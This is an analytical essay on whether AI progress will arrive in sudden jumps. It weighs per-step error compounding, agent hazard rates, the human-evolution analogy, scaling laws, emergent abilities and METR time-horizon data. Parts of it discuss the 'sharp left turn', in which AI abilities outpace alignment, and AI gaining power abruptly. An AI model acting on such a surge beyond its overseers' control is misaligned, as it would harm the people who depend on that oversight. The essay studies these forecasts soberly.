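An AI that gets each step right with probability 0.99 has a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task. If that probability rises to 0.999, the AI has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. When errors are rare, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length.

| Success rate per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Chance of completing 100 steps |
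|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

The horizon grows smoothly as p rises, with no critical threshold. The change looks sudden only to someone who needs a task of a particular length done. A 100-step task, for example, goes from practically impossible to fairly reliable as p rises from 90 to 99.9 percent. On a test of single steps, successive tenfold cuts in the error rate appear as gains of 9 points, then 0.9, then 0.09, so progress seems to be running out. Sinha and colleagues' "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" takes its title from this apparent slowdown.

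Researchers tested language models on a simple task whose main difficulty was its length. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached. In every turn it receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing fifteen turns without an error, which corresponds to about 95 percent accuracy per turn.

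Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the models' earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made, an effect called self-conditioning. Larger models were no better, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not have the problem. If a single mistake fails the whole task, self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon, because it starts only after the task has failed. It matters in ordinary work, where a mistake could otherwise be fixed.

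Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions the leading models of 2025 could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to success rates per step of about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 percent. GPT-5 would then be less than a fifth of a percentage point more accurate per step than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it could handle a task 18 times as long. Good performance on sums like these is necessary for long real-world tasks but not sufficient, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge.

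Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to more realistic work. METR, an evaluation group, had tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and recorded how long each took a human. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, so its success rate has a half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing a task that takes a human one day would have a 25 percent chance of finishing one that takes two days. The task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time, and the length for 99 percent success would be about a seventieth.

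The data fitted a constant half-life fairly well, but not perfectly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, put the 80 percent horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50 percent ones. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of reaching time t without failing is exp(−(t/λ)^κ). The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Better models failed less overall, but their κ was no lower. Ord accepted the result and withdrew his claim of a constant half-life in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

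The difference is large for anyone who needs high reliability. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would have a 99 percent horizon of nearly nine minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only about half a minute if κ were 0.6. Other curves fit METR's data just as well and imply different 99 percent horizons, so Ord regards these estimates as deeply uncertain.

It isn't clear that agents become less likely to fail at each step as they get further into a task. Suppose an agent gets 99.9 percent of steps right in half of its tasks and 98.1 percent in the other half, for an average of 99 percent. If every step had a 99 percent chance of success, the agent would complete 5 percent of 300-step tasks. It actually completes 37 percent, almost all of them from the easier half. Errors are correlated because an agent that fails at one step is likely to be in a hard task and to fail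 at other steps too. Pooling the results makes the failure rate per step seem to fall as tasks get longer, though it is constant within each task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this mixing could account for the whole pattern. Zhao simulated data with constant failure rates within tasks, and the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53. The same curves could even hide a failure rate that rises during a task. Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available models to test whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. In all four, the models did worse on the same opening steps when the task was twice as long. The longer lists of material in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause.

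If an agent notices and fixes a fraction c of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right has a horizon of about 69 steps, but if it also catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, its horizon rises to about 693. Learning to check its work could therefore give an AI a sudden gain on long tasks. Checking would help less when the cause of a mistake also keeps the AI from noticing it. Kwa and colleagues found that newer agents were much better at adapting after a mistake, but still struggled without clear feedback.

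Despite these complications, the simple formula often fits well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs on tasks of varying length, and steady decay of the form pⁿ best described the results in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some critical length and then dropped sharply, which is harder to predict than steady decay.

### Missing parts

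Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that human intelligence may have worked only once many abilities were all "good enough". An AI might lack just one of them, such as long-term memory, and improve dramatically once its developers add it.

If a job needs n separate abilities, and each works with probability q, the job succeeds with probability qⁿ. This is the same formula as for a chain of steps, but n is now the number of abilities. If a job needs ten abilities and each improves from 50 to 70 percent, the job's success rate rises from 0.1 percent to only 3 percent. Another 20-point improvement in each ability, to 90 percent, raises the success rate to 35 percent.

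If a job requires several abilities and one lags, progress in the others barely improves the results. A job that needs ten abilities, with nine at 95 percent and one at 5 percent, succeeds about 3 percent of the time. Perfecting the nine would raise that only to 5 percent, while bringing the last one up to 95 percent would raise it to 60 percent. Anyone who judged by results before the last ability improved would have thought the work on the other nine nearly worthless.

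However, success in this example is proportional to the weakest ability, so if the last part improves gradually, the result does too. For everything to "click", as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, the last part must either arrive suddenly or be useless until it is nearly complete, like a bridge that stops short of the far bank. They offer this as a possibility and don't argue that any particular ability works this way. The argument is also hard to test, because progress so far could be modest whether or not a part is missing.

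The mechanism fails when something can substitute for the missing part. An AI with no long-term memory can keep notes, or a human colleague can remind it of its earlier work. Results then improve earlier, and the eventual fix adds less. But help from people can also conceal how close the AI is to working alone. A company might see its mixed teams of people and AI improve steadily for years, and then find within a few months that the AI no longer needs the people. The teams' output might hardly change at that point, despite the AI's much greater independence.

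### When thresholds blur together

One objection is that sharp changes will average out, because the world contains many tasks and settings, each with its own threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, an AI's ability runs from 0 to 100, and the abilities the tasks require are spread evenly over that range. Each task becomes possible all at once, but every extra point of ability adds ten tasks, so the total rises in a straight line.

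METR's data seem to show a similar pattern. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if they had been independent. An agent therefore often either succeeds consistently at a given task or fails consistently, even though average success falls gradually as tasks get longer. This is relevant to the dispute over whether language models gain "emergent" abilities suddenly, since the answer can depend on whether researchers look at one task or at the average of many.

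Averaging over many tasks smooths out progress only if the tasks become possible at different levels of ability. Suppose all 1,000 tasks also require a form of memory that the AI gains when its ability reaches 60. None is possible before then, and the roughly 600 whose other requirements are already met become possible at once. The averaging argument is therefore strong when jumps arise separately in each task, but weak when most tasks depend on the same missing component. Better error checking would also let the AI complete longer tasks of many kinds at the same time.

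It is weaker still for results that need to happen only once to matter. If somebody added a little uranium at a time to each of a thousand lumps of different sizes, the number sustaining a chain reaction would rise gradually, but the first to do so would still endanger anyone standing next to it.

### What an observer could measure beforehand

Reactor operators have the best warning. As they pull out the control rods, which absorb neutrons, they count the neutrons and divide the original count by the new one. This ratio falls towards zero as k approaches 1. In DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication*, the count rises from 50 per second with the rods in place to 55 after they are pulled out two inches, 67 after four, and 500 after twelve. A straight line through the ratios reaches zero at about 13 inches, where the reactor will become critical.

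The warning comes early, because at four inches the count has risen by only a third, but a line through the readings at two and four inches already points to about 13 inches. A line through the readings at zero and two inches would have pointed to 22, so even here an observer needs more than a couple of measurements. The method works because the operators know which quantity is approaching its critical value and how the neutron count depends on it. A similar method for AI research would have to measure how much further progress each improvement in AI causes.

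For culture, researchers could pass a skill along a line of learners and record how many links it survives. In models like Lewis and Laland's, skills last longer as copying improves, so longer-lasting traditions would be a sign that a group was nearing the point where knowledge accumulates. An observer would also need to know how quickly the group adds new skills, because the threshold depends on the balance between the two. Researchers mostly can't make these measurements for human ancestors, because the archaeological record preserves tools but not the lessons that produced them.

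The success rate on a task with many steps gives almost no warning that an AI will soon be able to do it, so it is more useful to measure the error rate per step. An AI that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 100-step task about three times in 100,000, which most evaluators would record as zero. The error rate per step is easy to measure at that stage, and if it keeps halving at a steady pace, a forecaster can work out roughly when the long task will become possible. Zhao's results suggest two safeguards: running the same task several times, and checking accuracy at the same point in short and long versions of it. That would show whether the steps themselves get harder as the task gets longer.

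The measurement becomes harder as AI improves. Hamilton estimates that telling rival curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks when failures happen about once in 10,000 attempts. METR already warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A missing part gives the least warning, because overall results may barely improve until the AI gains it. Evaluators can still look for one by supplying the suspected part themselves. For example, they could give a forgetful AI a full set of notes written by a person and see how much better it does. Sinha and colleagues did something similar when they gave their models both the plan and the facts, and found that carrying out the plan was difficult in itself. If an AI does far better with such help, developers and regulators have good reason to watch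 for progress on that ability. The test only works for parts that somebody has thought of, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody understands intelligence well enough to list them all.

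## Whether the human case is good evidence about AI

Yudkowsky and Soares can't name the threshold that AI might cross, but they expect one because human ancestors seem to have crossed at least one. "If it can happen with humans," they write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, "it can probably happen with AIs too." In steps, their inference is:

1. The brains of human ancestors changed in small steps.
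2. Those changes gave humans far more power than any other ape.
3. So small changes to a mind can produce very large gains in power.
4. AI developers also improve their systems through small changes.
5. So a further small change to AI may produce a very large gain in power.

Fossils support the claim about small steps, at least for brain size. Humans became far more powerful than other apes, but mostly as societies, and mostly long after their brains had reached roughly their present size. AI Impacts finds it unclear whether humans succeeded because individuals became much more intelligent or because groups did, through innovations such as language. It also doubts that humans were unusually far ahead of earlier hominids at prospering physically and socially in the short term, which is what natural selection favors.

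Brain size may be what made the difference between chimpanzees and humans, but AI models have already grown by much more. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use the GPT models to show how quickly AI can triple in size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), GPT-3 had 175 billion, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is more than six triplings in four years, compared with roughly one between chimpanzees and humans. Each model was much better than the last, but none took power from anyone. This suggests that tripling a system's size isn't enough on its own, though parameters aren't neurons and there could still be a threshold at a larger size. AI Impacts adds that if extra hardware gave outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it, so hardware would cause a jump only if the opportunity for such gains appeared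 suddenly.

### Apes that nobody bred for science

Christiano objected in 2018 that chimpanzees are nearly useless for science because evolution never selected them for it. A chimpanzee's success at finding food, winning allies and raising young depends only loosely on the abilities that made humans powerful. Natural selection favours whatever helps individuals leave descendants now, and an individual gains little from passing on knowledge, even if its group would eventually gain enormously. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at technology or culture may therefore have existed but never spread. Once circumstances changed and those abilities began to help individuals reproduce, they could improve very quickly.

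Developers, by contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage, so Christiano expects its usefulness to rise much more steadily. The AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would already be doing valuable work. AI Impacts argues similarly that selecting for human-like success could probably produce agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable.

The prediction that weak AI would be useful has held up well. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". Programmers did come to rely on such assistants long before the assistants could do a programmer's whole job. This doesn't rule out a later jump in AI capabilities.

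Yudkowsky agreed that general ability should develop somewhat differently when people aim for it. But human ancestors evolved to chip hand-axes, carry water and outwit each other, and the same kind of brain could later handle the nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed to build nuclear power stations. Natural selection can add only so many genes in a few million years, so Yudkowsky thinks a fairly small change to an ape must have made all these fields possible together. He concludes that the range of possible minds must contain places where, as he told Christiano, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability", meaning that a small change adds many abilities at once.

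This is a good answer to the claim that Christiano's objection makes the human case irrelevant, because the change from ape to human was possible whatever natural selection favoured. But developers might reach human-level ability through a series of improvements that each bring a small benefit. We can't learn from the human case whether such a series exists, because natural selection was never a search for one.

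Yudkowsky also accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance, by explaining away the one known case and then treating smooth progress as the default. A reason to disregard chimpanzees isn't a reason to expect smooth progress, but Christiano bases that expectation on the normal pattern of human technology. Yudkowsky replied with examples of inventions whose forerunners had most of the ideas but little of the effect. Nobody, for example, launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. But people remember Bitcoin because it was unusually successful, so it is a poor guide to how often such jumps happen.

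Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first AI with truly general ability would be weaker than humans were when they became general. He thought this wouldn't slow progress much, because developers could then give the system 100 times as much computing power, which nobody could do for an early human. He and Christiano disagree about how long this weaker stage would last, and comparing humans with apes can't settle that question.

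*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a reply to Christiano's essay, counts human evolution as weak evidence for sudden gains in AI. It argues that natural selection can only take small steps, so if intelligence rose quickly along its path, the slope there must have been steep. Methods that deliberately look for the steepest way up should be even more likely to find such slopes. A commenter answered that evolution may have begun selecting for intelligence only recently and then made steady progress that was fast only by evolutionary standards. In that case, human evolution provides little evidence either way. The commenter seems right, because the reply's argument depends on when selection for intelligence began, which nobody knows.

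### Could developers overlook something as valuable as culture?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that Christiano's objection depends on two claims. The first, which Ngo gave a 50 percent chance, is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second, which he gave a 30 percent chance, is that developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to AI. If the two were independent, which they probably aren't, the chance that both are true would be 15 percent. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because these arguments are speculative and cover only a few of the relevant considerations.

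Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. They have different implications for AI.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate that this is the main reason | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't very useful without near-human thinking and social skills | 40% | A skill's value could rise abruptly once other skills are good enough |
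| It would be useful, but selection didn't directly favour it | 45% | Developers who reward the skill should get it earlier and more gradually |
| It is too complex to acquire without near-human thinking and social skills | 15% | A skill could develop quickly once its prerequisites are in place |

To explain why culture might not be useful enough, Ngo points to copying accuracy, since skills last much longer when learners make slightly fewer mistakes. The explanation that selection didn't favour culture fits Christiano's argument best. Language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners may not share good information in return. But animals have evolved other kinds of altruism, probably starting among relatives, so Ngo finds it odd that early forms of culture didn't spread the same way if they were so useful. Ngo still thinks a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could plausibly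 give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

Developers might also fail to see how useful something could be. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critique *Perceptrons* in 1969. Ngo suspects that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

How much a late discovery improves AI depends on how ideas and computing power combine. Suppose performance is the sum of the two, and a new idea adds 10 units. That doubles the performance of a system with 10 units of computing power but adds only 1 percent to one with 1,000, so new ideas make less difference as computing power grows. If performance is instead the product of the two, an idea that doubles it adds 10 units to the small system and 1,000 to the large one. Ngo guessed that AI had moved towards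 this second pattern, in which later ideas cause bigger jumps.

Developers may also fail to train AI for the abilities they want. They train a neural network on a goal they can measure rather than writing its detailed workings by hand. They then hope that the abilities it learns carry over to other tasks, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text. If an important skill barely helps with the measured goal, training may do little to develop it, for the same reason that natural selection did little to develop scientific ability.

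Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this misses Christiano's point, which is about what a process selects for rather than how well it searches. Shah gave the example of a physics student who later takes up abstract algebra and learns it quickly because of the physics. The student's algebra skill jumps suddenly, but only because the student hadn't been studying algebra before. Similarly, evolution wasn't selecting for intelligence or culture, whereas AI developers are. Shah would expect continuous progress even if developers searched as poorly as evolution, provided they kept judging AI by how useful it was.

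Shah's reply works if a partial version of each important skill is already somewhat useful. Selecting for usefulness can't gradually build a skill that is worthless until it is nearly complete. Ngo and Shah disagreed about this when they imagined people breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected much smoother progress than in human history, while Ngo leaned slightly towards progress being about as uneven. Nobody can run that experiment, but for AI, human help makes Shah's side more plausible, because people can make a system useful early by filling in for its missing skills, whereas an animal has to manage everything itself.

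### Knowledge that died with each generation

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) rejected the comparison altogether. "Sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a sudden surge in an AI's abilities that its alignment fails to keep up with. Pope thinks humans had such a surge for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

When most animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost. Only genes pass reliably to the next generation, and they change slowly. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while natural selection makes one. Pope estimates that if culture preserved just one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The estimate treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, which is very rough, though Pope thinks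 it probably underrates the brain.

Brains could have improved steadily for millions of years with little visible effect until people became able to pass on much of what they knew. Pope argues that AI training doesn't waste learning on a similar scale. Developers put most of their computing into training one large model, rather than training millions of small ones and keeping only a slightly better design. They do usually train each new model from scratch, but the new one uses far more computing than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest. Recovering everything the earlier models learned would help a little, but far less than culture helped humans.

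Christiano also compared culture with evolution in 2021, arguing that AI should overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do, just as cultural evolution overtook biological evolution when it became equally fast. Yudkowsky asked exactly when that had happened. Stone tools changed very little for more than a million years, and culture has plainly been faster than biology for the last 12,000 years, so culture must have overtaken biology sometime in between. This estimate is consistent with Christiano's picture of a gradual overtaking, but too vague to confirm it.

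Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that understanding how something happened doesn't make it irrelevant to everything else. If it did, people would have to discard most arguments from past cases. Pope replied in a comment that he was objecting more narrowly to treating the human surge as evidence for an AI surge and then trying to rescue it as a guide to other aspects of AI. His objection seems reasonable if he has found the whole cause of the human surge, but he may have found only part.

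The best reply to Pope comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that progress needs people to come up with ideas and pass them on, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope mainly discusses how ideas spread. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. In early 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available AI models couldn't yet do this to any significant degree. They had absorbed a huge amount of human knowledge, but they couldn't permanently discard their own mistakes and build on what was left.

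The archaeological record supports Byrnes. Hominins were handing down toolmaking long before the surge but hardly improving it, so if transmission alone caused the surge, it should have come much earlier. Pope could reply that they passed on too little, or too inaccurately, and we can't rule that out from the surviving tools. If Byrnes is right, AI could still be missing something that humans gained.

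Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible by other routes. AI might speed up AI research, or collect its own training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects these routes to be less abrupt than the human surge and easier to test beforehand, since researchers can already experiment with weak versions of both.

### Memory and continual learning

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both "from the get-go". This concession is significant because learning from others is the best-supported explanation for how humans pulled ahead of other apes, and AI started out with much of what humans had learned.

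That leaves Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of a missing part, which might be long-term memory or continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience. The human case is no evidence for this idea, which could still be true but needs support from evidence about AI. As they say, these gaps never held humans back. Chimpanzees also have long-term memories and learn all their lives, but they have not built a civilisation.

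A language model can keep information in three main ways. It can hold text in its context window, which is everything it can take into account at once. It can look things up in notes or documents outside the model. Developers can also train it further, which changes the model itself. Only further training is much like a person learning a trade, and in Byrnes's account it did not happen as the model worked.

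The newest systems can do a lot without clearly having that ability. METR's tests now include tasks that would take a person more than 16 hours, and an agent with notes and a long context window can keep track of its own work for that long. AI has also proved famous open conjectures since Byrnes wrote, so it can go well beyond existing human knowledge, at least in mathematics. But mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a finished proof with certainty. Byrnes was mainly concerned with fields that have no such check, like law, military strategy or running a business, where a system has to judge for itself whether an idea is good.

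An AI's success at long tasks or proofs does not establish that it becomes permanently better through its own work. A direct test would copy Byrnes's locked building. Researchers would let an AI work on one subject for a month, with no new data and no retraining by people, and then see whether it did better on fresh problems than at the start. They would also have to take away its notes to find out how much of the improvement was in the model itself.

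If developers do supply continual learning, it could arrive suddenly or gradually. In the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, one reader pointed to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman skill at board games within days by playing against itself. Another expected no such leap for language models, guessing that learning without human-made data would take less than 100 times as much computing as ordinary training, and perhaps only about five times as much, so developers would turn to it gradually as they ran short of good text. Unlike early humans, an AI has already read a large body of text, and a third commenter suggested that it might suddenly get much more out of that text if it became good at telling sound reasoning from bad.

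The evidence so far slightly favours gradual arrival. Notes, document search and longer context windows each supply part of what memory does for a person, and developers added them separately. AlphaZero is a reason not to rely on this too much, but every game it finished could be scored perfectly, and most real work can't be scored that way.

### How far the human case should change anyone's mind

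The difference between humans and chimpanzees proves that small changes can eventually produce a large gap, and neither Christiano nor Pope disputes this. But that gap is between apes and people, so it can't show how much room there is above the human level. It is weak evidence that AI will make a sudden jump.

Christiano suggested a way to limit how strongly the human case counts as evidence. Suppose that before looking at apes, someone gave a probability q to his explanation, that selection wasn't favouring the abilities that made humans powerful. If that explanation is enough to produce the gap between humans and apes, the gap had a probability of at least q even if small changes to minds never cause sudden gains. Seeing the gap can then raise the odds of sudden gains by a factor of at most 1/q.

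If q is 50 percent, the odds can at most double, so someone who began with a 10 percent belief in sudden gains should end at no more than 18 percent. If q is 10 percent, the odds can rise tenfold, and the same person could end at 53 percent. Yudkowsky distrusts high values of q for theories that "excuse away the few contradictory datapoints we have". A fairly high value seems reasonable here because natural selection clearly never rewarded science, though this may not account for the whole gap. Pope's argument lowers the figures further, since even a real jump in human ability may have had a cause that AI training lacks.

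The human case is even weaker evidence about when AI might pull ahead. Hundreds of thousands of years passed between the first tools too complex for one person to invent and the first farms, and nobody knows how to convert generations of hominins into versions of a model.

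## How smooth AI progress has been

AI's own history is better evidence about AI than human evolution is, and there is plenty of it, because researchers have tested hundreds of models on shared sets of problems. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this history looks incremental from some points of view, but say it looks "rather jumpy" from others. They give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It was a fairly small improvement over rival designs on researchers' graphs, but people used it to build AI that was useful in ways earlier AI wasn't.

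### Training loss

The smoothest measure of progress is the loss that developers use to train language models. The model reads some text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If it gave a probability of p to the token that did come next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent and 2.30 for 10 percent. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss over billions or trillions of tokens.

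A scaling law is a formula that predicts this average from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found simple laws of this kind that held over many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted a more exact one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

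L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. No amount of training can bring the loss below 1.69, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.

For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.18. Making both numbers ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computing and lowers the loss to 1.94. Another tenfold increase in both lowers it to 1.81. The gap between the loss and its floor of 1.69 roughly halves each time, from 0.49 to 0.25 to 0.12, and the loss never drops suddenly at any size. The three losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among about nine, seven and six equally likely tokens.

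This regularity may come from averaging over many small jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text takes a vast number of separate skills, and that a model learns each one all at once, starting with the most common. If the k-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), the loss that remains after n skills falls smoothly, roughly in proportion to n^−a.

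Developers can predict a model's loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the company found some abilities hard to predict. On one task, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did well.

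### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply once the models reached about 13 billion parameters.

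Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharpness came from the scoring. A five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is correct, so as a model's accuracy per digit rises from 50 to 90 percent, its score rises from 3 to 59 percent. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 models improved gradually. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

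This explains the jump, but an invoice with one wrong digit is still wrong, so people who need a fully correct answer still see the ability appear suddenly. Partial credit is most useful as a warning of such jumps, but only if evaluators choose the right measure beforehand.

Later work supports parts of both positions. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier results and found that scores on particular tasks improved predictably with scale in only 39 percent of cases. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same small models that differed only in their random starting points. Some copies learned a task and others never did. The share that learned it changed smoothly with size, but a single run could look like a breakthrough. A developer usually trains only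 one model at the largest size, so it sees only one of the possible outcomes.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) extends the doubt about scoring to every measure of AI. Lewis argues that AI has no scale like Celsius, on which each degree is the same amount of warming. Researchers need a scale with equal units of improvement to call one step large and another small.

### The length of tasks that AI can finish

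METR calculates each model's time horizon by fitting the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes. A more able model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50 percent horizon the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates play no part in this calculation. The exponential growth on METR's chart therefore comes from the data and not from the formula.

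GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. METR put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. METR published its latest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

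From 2019 through 2025, the horizon roughly tripled each year. When it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold a year. If GPT-4's four-minute horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached a little over four hours by September 2026, about a tenth of a working week.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is much better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the error grew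 with task length, which would make the slope wrong. This could happen if, for instance, METR had given harder tasks to stronger people.

Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024. If they had been improving at a constant rate, their horizons should have grown more slowly after that. Instead, their horizons grew faster, so the underlying acceleration was probably larger than it appears on METR's chart.

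It is much harder to tell whether any single model was a jump. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that this was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours, so the real change could have been anywhere from no increase to more than a tenfold one. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it still had relatively few that were hard enough for the newest models.

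The long-run trend in AI time horizons became a poor guide for forecasting when its slope changed, as a forecast described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, and the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for faster recent growth and guessed 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours, or a working week. By early March, Cotra already thought this guess was much too low. The outcome was near the top of the forecast range.

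METR's usual tasks also have answers that a program can check. The November update added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

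The gap may be even wider in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that leading models in September had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on tasks like METR's. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from another index and some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. A tenfold correction would still leave a gap of about 13 times for OpenAI and 18 times for Google.

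### One scale for many tests

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index, much as examiners compare students who sat different exams. A model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and Epoch estimates both from all the results together. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

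The following table lists some of the models that set records in Epoch's data. Many of the scores are uncertain by a few points.

| Model | Release | Score | Points above the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | First in the series |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
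| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

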